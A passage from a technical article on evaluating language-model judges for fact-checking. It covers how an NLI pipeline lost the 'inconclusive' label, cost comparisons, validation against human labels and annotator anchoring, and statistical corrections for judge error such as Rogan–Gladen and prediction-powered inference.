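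### How a pipeline lost the inconclusive label

A combining rule can remove a label that the classifier itself provides, as in the scientific-claim pipeline in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*. The pipeline gave a decided verdict to 978 of 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence, so its recall for such claims was 5%.

The pipeline retrieved five sentences for each claim, and a DeBERTa classifier scored the claim against each sentence separately. If R_i is the relevance of sentence i, and e_i and c_i are its probabilities of entailment and contradiction, then the support score is

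P = Σ R_i e_i / (Σ R_i e_i + Σ R_i c_i).

The pipeline returned *support* if P was at least 0.52, *contradict* if P was at most 0.48, and *not enough evidence* if P was in between. The formula for P doesn't include the neutral probability, so the claim mentioned earlier got a P of 0.551 and the verdict *support*, even though its neutral probability was 97%.

The researchers left out the neutral score because the scores of four irrelevant sentences could outweigh one sentence that clearly supports the claim. But they chose the rule and its threshold on 166 claims that all had a decided label, and they counted every *not enough evidence* verdict as an error, which favours rules that rarely return that label. They also tried a rule that used the single highest probability and required it to pass a threshold. This rule would have left a claim open if all its sentences were neutral, but it did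 worse on the 166 claims, where leaving a claim open was always an error.

In 61.5% of the 978 errors, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral. Returning *not enough evidence* in all those cases would have raised recall from 5% to about 63%. But a high neutral share doesn't prove that evidence is missing, since one claim with a 96% share had the gold label *support*.

Overall, the classifier had a macro F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.79 for Qwen3 8B, a small language model that saw the same five sentences together. Almost all of the gap came from CliniFact, where the classifier's accuracy was 27%, compared with 79% to 84% for the language models. On SciFact, where every claim in the test was supported or contradicted, the classifier's accuracy was 74%, within the language models' range of 70% to 78%. All the inconclusive claims came from CliniFact, so part of the gap could be due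 to its clinical subject matter rather than the inconclusive label.

To combine the strengths of both tools, the researchers accepted a decided verdict only when the classifier and the language model agreed. With Qwen3, this corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones, and macro F1 fell to 0.74. When the two agreed, the verdict was right 91% of the time, but they agreed on only 31% of claims.

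### Cost and choice of tool

*MiniCheck* reports that checking about 13,000 claims at 2024 prices cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4, more than 400 times as much. Cheap language models have since narrowed that gap for most users. Sinha's GPT-4o mini judge cost about $0.10 per 1,000 answers.

| Checker | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | $0.02 |
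| GPT-4o mini, in Sinha's test | $0.10 |
| GPT-3.5, in the MiniCheck test | $0.37 |
| GPT-4, in the MiniCheck test | $8.23 |

The texts differed in length, so the GPT-4o mini figure is only roughly comparable with the others. MiniCheck's figure assumes a graphics card rented at $0.80 an hour and kept busy the whole time. At these prices, someone with 10,000 claims would save less than a dollar by choosing MiniCheck over a cheap judge. MiniCheck makes more sense for a service that checks millions of answers a day, where the saving adds up, or for an organisation that can't send its documents to an outside company.

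A different advantage of sentence encoders is that a system can store and reuse their vectors. To compare 1,000 claims with 10,000 passages, an encoder runs 11,000 times, once for each text, and a program then compares the vectors with simple arithmetic. A classifier or judge would have to read 10 million pairs. For 93% of claims in the scientific-claim study, a small encoder ranked at least one sentence that people had marked as evidence in its top five. Adding a search for matching words raised this to 94%.

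| Task | Suitable tool |
|---|---|
| Finding the passages that bear on a claim | Sentence encoder |
| Catching answers that belong to a different question | Sentence encoder |
| Discarding passages that can't answer the question | Encoder trained for groundedness |
| Checking very many claims as supported or unsupported | MiniCheck or a similar trained checker |
| Finding errors in text that stays close to its source | Entailment graph, or a language model judge |
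| Telling *false* from *inconclusive*, or applying a new labelling scheme | Language model judge |

Sinha suggests using a cheap model as a first filter and sending only the flagged answers to a judge. Whether this helps depends on how often the filter flags faithful answers. On HaluEval, an encoder set to catch 95% of errors would also flag every faithful answer, so it would save almost no judge calls, and the 5% of errors it missed would never reach the judge.

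The pair of NLI classifiers would do somewhat better. With equal numbers of faithful and unsupported answers, it would send (93.2% + 57%) / 2, or 75%, to the judge. If the pair and the judge make their mistakes independently, the judge would catch 0.932 × 67%, or 62%, of all errors, compared with 67% on its own, and false alarms would fall from 7% to 4%. Saving a quarter of the calls would therefore lower detection by about five points. When the judge costs $0.10 per 1,000 answers, the money saved is seldom worth the additional missed errors.

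## Agreement with human labels

Researchers validate a judge by having people label some of the same claims and comparing the two sets of labels. The result depends on how people labeled the claims, because people also miss evidence, read the same words differently and tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen.

A sound validation has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the claims that the judge will have to check.
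2. Give people the same references and label definitions as the judge, but not its verdicts.
3. Have at least two people label each claim independently, and measure how often they agree.
4. Settle the disagreements to get one gold label per claim, but keep the original labels.
5. Compare the verdicts with the gold labels separately for each label, and set the result beside the agreement between people.

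A sample of 200 claims gives a usable estimate of the judge's overall accuracy but only a rough one of its accuracy on a rare label. If the judge gets 180 right, the 95% interval for its overall accuracy is about 85% to 93%. If only 20 of the claims are inconclusive and it gets 16 of those right, the interval for that label is 58% to 92%.

Judges can also be tested without human labels. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes adding increasing numbers of errors to answers and measuring how closely the drop in each method's factuality score tracks the added errors. Language model judges generally tracked the errors less closely than the other methods in the test. This test shows whether a judge's scores respond to errors, but human labels are still needed to check whether its thresholds between labels match people's.

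### Labelling before or after seeing the verdict

In the TREC 2024 track, annotators labelled sentence-passage pairs from scratch for 22 topics. For 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it. The table gives the agreement that Thakur and colleagues found. The last four rows are calculated from their published counts.

| | From scratch | After seeing GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
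| Pairs | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same label | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o's recall on full support | 74% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's recall on partial support | 49% | 72% |
| GPT-4o's recall on no support | 40% | 52% |

Agreement was 16 points higher when the annotators had seen GPT-4o's label. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen, probably explains part of the gap. The gap was largest for partial support, where the right label is a matter of degree and it is easiest to accept someone else's. But the two sets covered different topics, which may have differed in difficulty. Seeing a label can also help annotators find a sentence they would have missed, so part of the gap may reflect better labels.

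Another person then relabelled 537 of the disagreements from scratch. On topics where the first annotator had also worked from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first annotator 31% of the time. On topics where the first annotator had seen GPT-4o's label, the figures were 52% and 37%. If the annotators who saw the label had overruled it only when it was clearly wrong, this person should have agreed with them far more often.

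Some mistakes by the first annotators were oversights. One answer stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the annotator chose "no support". GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same, or choosing "partial support" when a passage only shared the sentence's theme.

GPT-4o also gave higher support ratings overall than the human assessors. With the track's weights, its labels for the first set of topics give an average support of 64%, compared with 53% for the human labels. The two sets of labels produce similar rankings of the systems, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 (1 means identical rankings). GPT-4o was therefore more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how much of an answer its citations support.

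Showing annotators the judge's verdict may be a good way to produce labels quickly, but those labels shouldn't be used to validate the same judge. Readers of a validation study should check whether annotators saw the verdict, since this could change the measured agreement by as much as the difference between a weak judge and a good one.

### Comparing a judge with one person or a consensus

Medical records are a harder test because the annotators need clinical training. In *FACTEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had language models split 2,168 clinical notes into single facts. GPT-4o then judged whether each note supported the facts and whether the facts together covered each sentence of the note. Clinical experts labelled about 3,500 pairs of text and claim. The researchers used 2,468 of these to develop the judge and a separate random sample of 1,036 to test it, so fitting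 the prompt to the development data didn't inflate the test results.

Fleiss' kappa was 0.67 on pairs that two experts had labelled. GPT-4o accepted 96% of the pairs the experts accepted (recall 0.96), but the experts rejected 14% of the pairs it accepted (precision 0.86). As in the TREC study, the model accepted too many pairs, in this case about 12% more than the experts did (0.96/0.86 ≈ 1.12).

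The hospital study by Chung and colleagues allows a closer comparison between a judge and individual people. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 claims as *supported*, *not supported* or *not addressed*, and the majority label became the gold label. Other clinicians decided the gold label for the 478 claims that received three different labels. The first round of labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

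Pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of atomic claims from summaries written by a language model, but on only 73.3% from summaries written by doctors. Many of the doctors' claims had no clear support in the records because the doctors had drawn on conversations and notes that the records didn't include.

The clinicians disagreed most about the two negative labels. Among claims that at least one clinician had marked *not supported*, pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time. A two-to-one split counts as 33% agreement, because one of the three pairs matches. After accounting for claims that received three different labels, all three clinicians chose *not supported* for only about 5% to 8% of this group. Because people so rarely agree on how to distinguish the two negative labels, a judge can't reliably match them on it.

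The judge had trouble with the same distinction and tended to choose *not supported* where the clinicians preferred *not addressed*. Merging the two labels raised its agreement with the clinicians on doctors' summaries by 10% to 15%, to about 79%. The definitions may have contributed to the confusion, because *not supported* covered both contradicted and partly supported claims.

On summaries written by a language model, the judge agreed with the consensus at least as often as pairs of clinicians agreed with each other. Chung and colleagues suggest that the judge is therefore better than the average clinician at this task. But this compares the judge with a consensus, which contains fewer individual mistakes, and the clinicians with one another.

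A fairer comparison sets each clinician against the consensus too. If at least two of three people agree on every claim, a person matches the majority on average

(1 + A) / 2

of the time, where A is the agreement between pairs. (When all three agree, both numbers are 1. When they split two to one, A is 1/3 and the average match is 2/3.) This gives about 94% for atomic claims, where the judge scored 88.8%, and 92% for sentences, where it scored 92.7%. The clinicians' figures flatter them slightly, because each one's own label counted towards the majority. Still, the judge probably did worse than a typical clinician on atomic claims and about as well on sentences.

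### Mistakes and ambiguity in the gold labels

A consensus can also be wrong. Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and concluded that 117 (6.7%) were mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. These rates don't apply to the full benchmarks, because a language model had already removed about 42% of the claims as too vague or subjective to check.

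Checking every example by hand would have taken a long time, so the researchers used language models to find the doubtful ones:

1. Four models checked each claim. In 40% of the examples, at least one of them disagreed with the gold label.
2. Three further judges, all built on GPT-4o mini, assessed the disagreeing model's reasoning for completeness, coherence and soundness. An example stayed in only if all three approved.
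3. Two of the paper's authors examined each of the remaining 344 examples. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable.

The two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of these examples before a second round of review. In the end, they attributed 68 of the disagreements to mistakes by the model, which had most often missed a detail of the claim or misread the evidence. The rest were the mislabelled and ambiguous examples.

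Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples into four kinds, which cover all but 2.5% of them.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the text is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The text mentions a photographer called Richardson, and the claim is about Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic: the wording has several readings | 29.6% | A company calls its tweet a joke and says it meant no offence, and the claim is that it apologised |
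| Knowledge: the reader needs a fact from elsewhere | 20.1% | The text lists a phonetic symbol, and the claim is that the language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical: the answer depends on rounding | 10.1% | The text gives 1000.3, and the claim gives 1000 |

Annotation guidelines could settle most of the numerical cases with a rule on rounding, and many of the knowledge cases with a list of facts that annotators may assume. But no general rule can determine whether "no offence was meant" is an apology.

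Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the models. These are the macro F1 scores of the five models that ranked highest on the original labels, excluding the four that had helped find the doubtful examples.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
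| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, but it finished only half a point behind fourth place, which is too little to rank two models on about 1,600 examples. o1's four-point lead over MiniCheck is more convincing. On the original labels, MiniCheck had been slightly ahead of o1.

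### Rechecking only the disputed labels

Using models to choose which labels people recheck saves a lot of work. With two annotators per example, each taking about four minutes, rechecking 344 examples takes about 46 hours, while rechecking all 1,749 would take 233. But the method is biased because it can find a wrong gold label only if a model disagrees with it, so mistakes that the models share with the original annotators stay in the data.

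The effect could have been large at TREC, where GPT-4o and the annotators agreed on 56% of the pairs labelled from scratch. If the organisers had replaced the gold label on every disagreement with a new person's label, and that person had sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time, as in the recheck, GPT-4o's agreement would have risen to 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.51, or 78%. Even random labels would have raised it to about 71%, since a third of them would have matched GPT-4o's by chance.

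Seo and colleagues therefore excluded the four models that picked the examples from their ranking. That removes the most direct bias, but other models may make the same mistakes as those four and benefit from the same corrections. In the TREC recheck, a Llama model agreed with GPT-4o on the disputed pairs far more than with the annotators (on the topics labelled from scratch, kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the annotators). So MiniCheck could have fallen partly because it is less like the models that chose the examples.

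The scores on the ambiguous examples also show the effect of this selection. Against the original labels, o1's macro F1 on them was only 9.4, compared with 13.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.9 for MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks label ambiguous claims in different ways, which could explain scores near the level of guessing but not scores so far below it. A simpler explanation is that each example was included because a strong model had rejected its label, so any model that gives similar verdicts would score badly.

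The corrections may also be biased towards accepting claims. The four models used the lenient SAFE prompt, so they were more likely to challenge a label that rejected a claim than one that accepted it. Among the CNN news summaries, the number of supported claims rose from 47 to 62 after the review, while the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21. The original labels may have been too strict, but lenient models would tend to produce the same pattern.

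The annotators may also have been anchored by the models' reasoning, which they read before deciding whether it was right. Their instructions encouraged them to ask ChatGPT for help, though not to trust it fully. A safer procedure would hide the models' reasoning until the annotators had chosen a label. It would also mix in a random sample of examples on which the models and the gold label agree, without telling the annotators which examples were in dispute. The error rate in that sample would show how many wrong gold labels the models had missed.

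### When people have good reasons to disagree

Removing ambiguous claims makes a test cleaner but less like real use, where a judge has to check them too. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), whom Seo and colleagues cite, argue in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* that people can disagree about an inference even when they are all careful. On this view, the split between labels is part of the correct answer, and using a single gold label discards it.

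Suppose 100 people label a claim, and 60 choose *true*, 30 *inconclusive* and 10 *false*. If *true* is the only gold label, *inconclusive* and *false* both count as wrong. A score based on the share of people who chose the same label would give them 0.30 and 0.10, and so penalize the more defensible error less. In the MultiNLI items that Madaan and colleagues read, this score would have given Llama credit for an answer that 31 of 100 people shared.

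The split also affects what "human-level" agreement means. Two people chosen at random would agree on this claim with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%. A judge that answered *true* would agree with a random person 60% of the time, so a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by giving the most common answer.

Most datasets have too few labels per claim to measure how much people disagree about it. If 30% of people would disagree with the majority on a two-answer question, three annotators would still all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³). A unanimous label from three people is therefore weak evidence that a claim is clear.

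The usual reply is that somebody has to act on the verdict. An editor has to keep or remove a citation, and can't decide which just from knowing that 60% of readers would accept it. Many disagreements also come from oversights, like the one about Taylor Swift's age, and treating those as legitimate readings would lower the standard for the judge. A label such as *inconclusive* can't represent the split either, because people may divide evenly between *true* and *false* over the apology while hardly anyone thinks the text leaves the matter open.

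Researchers who keep each person's label can use a single label to decide what happens to a claim and still report the judge's accuracy separately for claims on which people agreed and claims on which they split. Models seem to disagree on the same claims as people do. In the study by Seo and colleagues, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with each other on 85.3% of the clear examples and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones.

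### Fixing the conditions behind a label

Some disagreements arise only because annotators worked under different conditions. Two annotators can disagree about who runs a company and both be right if they checked on different dates. They can also both be right when they disagree about whether evidence exists, if only one of them accepted a blog as a source. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, October 2026) presents a Japanese benchmark that records these conditions with each label.

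The benchmark has 1,913 claims from language models' answers to 85 questions derived from misleading posts on Japanese social media. Each label applies as of a stated date. For example, the claim "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee" is refuted as of 15 February 2026. For each claim, three annotators examined the same set of web pages, all from a fixed list of 1,397 accountable domains. They also marked whether the claim answers the question directly or only adds a detail.

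One annotator's label can override the majority. If one annotator finds evidence that refutes a claim and the other two answer *not enough information*, the gold label is *refuted*. This makes sense when annotators have to search up to ten pages, because they can easily miss a passage. The rule would be riskier with a single short reference, because one annotator who reads too much into the text could overrule two who read it carefully.

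To check the labels, two more people relabelled 50 claims using the passages that the first annotators had chosen. Their labels and the gold label all matched on 94% of the claims. Agreement on how to read the evidence is therefore high, but this check doesn't test whether the first annotators found the right passages.

Six models then labelled each of the 1,738 checkable claims as *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough information*. The table gives macro F1 scores, as percentages, for three of the models. LLM-jp-4 is a small open model for Japanese. All the prompts included the date.

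| Material given with the claim | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.7 | 59.3 | 47.4 |
| The deciding passage | 77.6 | 76.1 | 74.1 |
| The page text around that passage | 71.6 | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Excerpts from up to ten pages | 70.5 | 70.7 | 61.8 |
| The excerpts, the question and the full answer | 69.0 | 69.1 | 38.9 |

The three models perform almost equally well when the prompt gives them the deciding passage, but the small model does much worse than the others when they have to find the evidence among several pages. Validating a small judge only on passages that people selected will therefore overstate how well it works in a system that searches for evidence.

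Adding the question and the full answer to the prompt worsened the judgments of all four small open models. When given the deciding passage, LLM-jp-4 called 54% of claims supported without the added text and 93% with it, although the prompt told it to use that text only to work out what the claim refers to. The model seems to have treated the answer as evidence for the claims in it. Niwa and colleagues added the question and answer together, so the question alone may be harmless. It is best to leave the full answer out of the prompt when the judge is a small model.

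An overall score can also hide errors on the most important claims. When the models received the page text without the date, Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 77.0% of the supplementary claims but only 67.0% of those that directly answered the question. GPT-5.1 was right on 74.7% and 70.7%, respectively. Claude was more accurate overall, but GPT-5.1 would be the better choice for someone who mainly wants to know whether the answer is right.

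### Scores on grounding benchmarks

Grounding benchmarks measure how well models keep to a source document when they write, and most use judges for scoring. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven prompts with each of three judges on about 400 human-labelled responses. A response counted as accurate only if everything in it that needed support had it. The results below are from January 2025 and are for the prompt chosen for each judge.

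| Judge | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Ungrounded responses accepted | Grounded responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.5 | 87.0% | 56.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 83.5% | 45.2% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 80.5% | 32.3% | 17.2% |

Roughly six in seven of the responses were grounded, so a judge that accepted everything would have been about 86% accurate. Gemini was hardly better at 87%, and it accepted more than half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy but caught the most ungrounded responses. The scores are also slightly inflated, because Jacovi and colleagues picked the best of seven prompts using the same responses on which they reported the results.

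The benchmark later became one of four in a wider suite. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives grounding scores from December 2025, which rate models as writers, not as judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest (74.2%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding but much better on questions it had to answer from memory (76.4% compared with 63.2%), so a model's knowledge is a poor predictor of how closely it follows a document.

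Most scores in *The FACTS Leaderboard* have a margin of error of about two points. That margin covers the chance variation from using a limited set of prompts, but not systematic errors by the judges. If the judges accepted a tenth of the ungrounded responses and made no other mistakes, a model whose responses were grounded 60% of the time would score 64%, an error about twice the margin.

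## Correcting reported rates for the judge's errors

Researchers can correct a reported rate if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, which they can estimate from claims people have labelled.

### Two labels

Suppose a judge labels every claim either supported or unsupported. Its sensitivity s is the share of supported claims that it accepts, and its specificity c is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If people would call a share θ of the claims supported, the judge accepts a share

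p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. If the sensitivity is 0.90, the specificity is 0.80 and the judge accepts half of the claims, the corrected rate is 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%. Out of 100 claims, the judge rightly accepts 39 of the 43 supported ones and wrongly accepts 11 of the other 57.

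*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language models and derives the direction of the bias. In this example, the judge's errors cancel when two thirds of the claims are supported. The reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it, so a true 10% becomes 27% and a true 90% becomes 83%. The errors also shrink differences between models by a factor of s + c − 1, which is 0.7 here, so two models that are really 10 points apart appear 7 points apart.

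Real checkers also err in both directions. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared five checkers on LLM-AggreFact. On one set of dialogue summaries, all five had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%, but three reported too few unsupported claims and two reported too many. The errors grew when one unsupported sentence was enough to fail a summary. GPT-4 Turbo's worst underestimate of a system's error rate was 12.9 points for single claims and 29.8 points for whole summaries.

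### The interval around a corrected rate

The sensitivity and specificity come from a sample, so the corrected rate is uncertain even if the judge has checked every claim. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²,

where n is the number of judged claims, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled claims that people called supported and unsupported. With 10,000 verdicts and 200 labelled claims, the 43% in the example has a 95% margin of 7.3 points. A million verdicts would reduce the margin only to 7.1 points, because they add nothing to what is known about the judge's errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point and warns that a small s + c − 1 amplifies every source of uncertainty.

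If the 200 labelled claims are a random sample of the claims being measured, researchers could ignore the judge and report the share that people called supported. The margin would be 6.9 points, slightly narrower than with the correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out when the correction does better. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half of the claims are supported, and by the same formula about 93% when nine in ten are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval, a similar test. The correction is more useful when the labelled claims come from an earlier dataset with a different share of supported claims.

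The interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use a later interval, calculated after adding one right and one wrong verdict to each group of labelled claims. In their simulations, it contained the true rate about 95% of the time, as intended.

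### Three labels

With three labels, a table replaces sensitivity and specificity. Each row below shows how a hypothetical judge labels the claims with a given gold label.

| Gold label | Judged true | Judged false | Judged inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| False | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Inconclusive | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

If the gold shares are 50% true, 20% false and 30% inconclusive, the judge labels 52% of the claims true (0.90 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.30). The next table gives all the shares for this dataset and for a second one with many more inconclusive claims.

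| Dataset | Labels from | True | False | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | People | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| | Judge | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Second | People | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| | Judge | 32.5% | 15% | 52.5% |

In the first dataset, 18% of the verdicts are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the share of each label is within two points of its gold share. Anyone who validated the judge by comparing only these shares would think it nearly perfect. In the second dataset, the same judge overstates the share of true claims by 12.5 points.

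To recover the gold shares t, f and i from the judge's shares in the second dataset, one solves

0.90t + 0.05f + 0.20i = 0.325,

0.80f + 0.10i = 0.15,

t + f + i = 1.

The second equation gives f = 0.1875 − 0.125i. Substituting this and t = 1 − f − i into the first equation gives 0.59375i = 0.415625, so i = 0.70, f = 0.10 and t = 0.20. In matrix notation, if M is the error table and j is the row of judged shares, the gold shares are jM⁻¹.

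Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested this method on simulated review scores with six labels, using 1,000 items and 200 labelled ones. The correction brought five of the six counts closer to the truth but made their standard errors two to five times as large.

The bootstrap is a simple way to get an interval. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the labelled claims, with repeats allowed, and another from the judge's verdicts. It rebuilds the error table, inverts it, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises resampling the unit that matches the design. If several claims come from one answer, that would mean drawing whole answers. With 10,000 verdicts and 300 randomly chosen labelled claims from the second dataset, the interval for the share of true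 claims would run from about 14% to 26%.

### When the correction fails

The method assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and in the data to be corrected. The share of each gold label can differ between the two, but the kinds of claim within each label must occur in the same proportions. Suppose the judge labels as true 40% of the inconclusive claims that the reference partly supports, such as "treatment cut relapse by a third", and none of those on which the reference is silent. If half of the inconclusive claims in the sample are partly supported, the table will show that the judge labels 20% of inconclusive claims true. If three quarters are partly supported in the second dataset, the rate there is 30%. The judge would then label 39.5% of all claims in that dataset true, and correcting this with the old table would give 30%, although the gold share is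 20%.

Godbole and Jia found that such changes can make the correction harmful. They used a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters to estimate how often six language models had made unsupported claims in RAGTruth. They measured the checker's error rates on one model's texts and used them to correct the estimates for the other five. The table shows the average error of the estimates, in percentage points.

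| Source of the texts | No correction | Corrected with another model's error rates | Threshold adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction helped on only one of the four. It did worst when the checker's error rates were estimated on output from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made the fewest unsupported claims and so provided few examples of claims the checker could miss. The average error on CNN and Daily Mail news then reached 65.6 points. Adjusting the checker's threshold until its rate matched the human rate on the labelled texts worked better, but this requires a checker that returns a score.

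An impossible corrected rate, such as one above 100%, is a clear sign that something is wrong with the correction. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrected the accuracy of seven judges that choose the better of two answers, and 30 of the 35 corrected values exceeded 100%. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on one kind of error went from 95% to 174%. The judges' error rates used in the correction came from the full test set, which was harder than the subsets they were applied to.

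A second kind of failure occurs when two rows of the table are nearly alike, or when one row is nearly a mixture of the others. Judge A from the first section never returns *inconclusive*. It labels 60% of the inconclusive claims true and 40% false, the same split it would give a mixture of 59% true and 41% false claims. Because the two cases produce the same verdicts, the table has no inverse. If a row is only close to such a mixture, an inverse exists, but small changes in the judged shares produce much larger changes in the corrected ones. Merging two labels before the correction may then be the only option.

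Small samples cause the same instability, because the row for a rare label may rest on only a few labelled claims. With 48 labelled items in each of two experimental conditions, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports an interval of −14.6 to +19.7 points for the corrected difference between them. Small samples can also produce negative shares, which *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) describes as a common problem in disease surveys. With the sensitivity and specificity used above, a judge that accepted 15% of claims would have a corrected rate of −7%.

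### Prediction-powered inference

Inverting the error table uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors. When people label a random sample of the target claims, those labels also say something about the rate itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use both kinds of information. Their estimate is

judge's rate on all claims + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

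Suppose a judge accepts 50% of 10,000 claims. In a random sample of 200 of them, people accept 45% and the judge accepts 52%. The judge's rate was 7 points too high on the sample, so subtracting 7 points from 50% gives a corrected estimate of 43% for all 10,000 claims.

If the judge is poor, this can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

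human rate + λ(judge's rate on all claims − judge's rate on the sample).

With λ = 0 the judge has no effect on the estimate, and with λ = 1 the formula is the same as the first one. The λ that gives the narrowest interval is calculated from the data. With λ = 0.7, the corrected rate in the example is 45 + 0.7 × (50 − 52), or 43.6%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. For a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80, 10,000 verdicts and 200 randomly sampled labels, its formulas give these 95% margins around a true rate of 43%.

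| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.0 points, but centred on 50% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 6.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.5 points |
| PPI++ | 5.0 points |

With 200 human labels and the judge, PPI++ gives the same margin of error as about 380 human labels would give without a judge.

The method works for three labels when applied to each label's share separately. It doesn't require inverting the table, so it works even for Judge A. That judge never answers "inconclusive", so the estimate for that label is just the human rate. But the human-labelled sample has to come from the dataset being corrected. If people had labelled only the first dataset above, where the judge's share of true claims was 2 points too high, the method would correct the second dataset's 32.5% to 30.5%. Inverting the table gives the right answer, 20%.

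Weak judges add little to the information in the human labels. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on three sets of 414 to 494 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of each set as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan–Gladen correction. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also proves that PPI++ can make estimates worse in practical settings, and that its intervals can contain the true value less often than they should.

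*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb from simulations. The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones should be at least 0.4 for the judge to be worth using, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The judge in the table above reaches 0.48. Arawjo's software does not calculate anything from fewer than 15 human labels.

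Researchers can also choose which claims people label. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) ask the model how confident it is and have people label more of the items it seems likely to get wrong. They then weight each human label by the inverse of the item's chance of selection, so a claim that had a one in ten chance counts ten times. This keeps the estimate unbiased even if the model's stated confidence is unreliable, as it often is for judges.

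### The due-diligence study

*Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues, 2025) used PPI++ on an assistant that helps an investment fund examine companies before buying them. The assistant answered 121 questions about one company's documents, 20 times each. GPT-4o then judged whether each sentence followed from the sources it cited, and people labelled a sample. The last column shows how many human labels would have been needed for an equally precise estimate without the judge.

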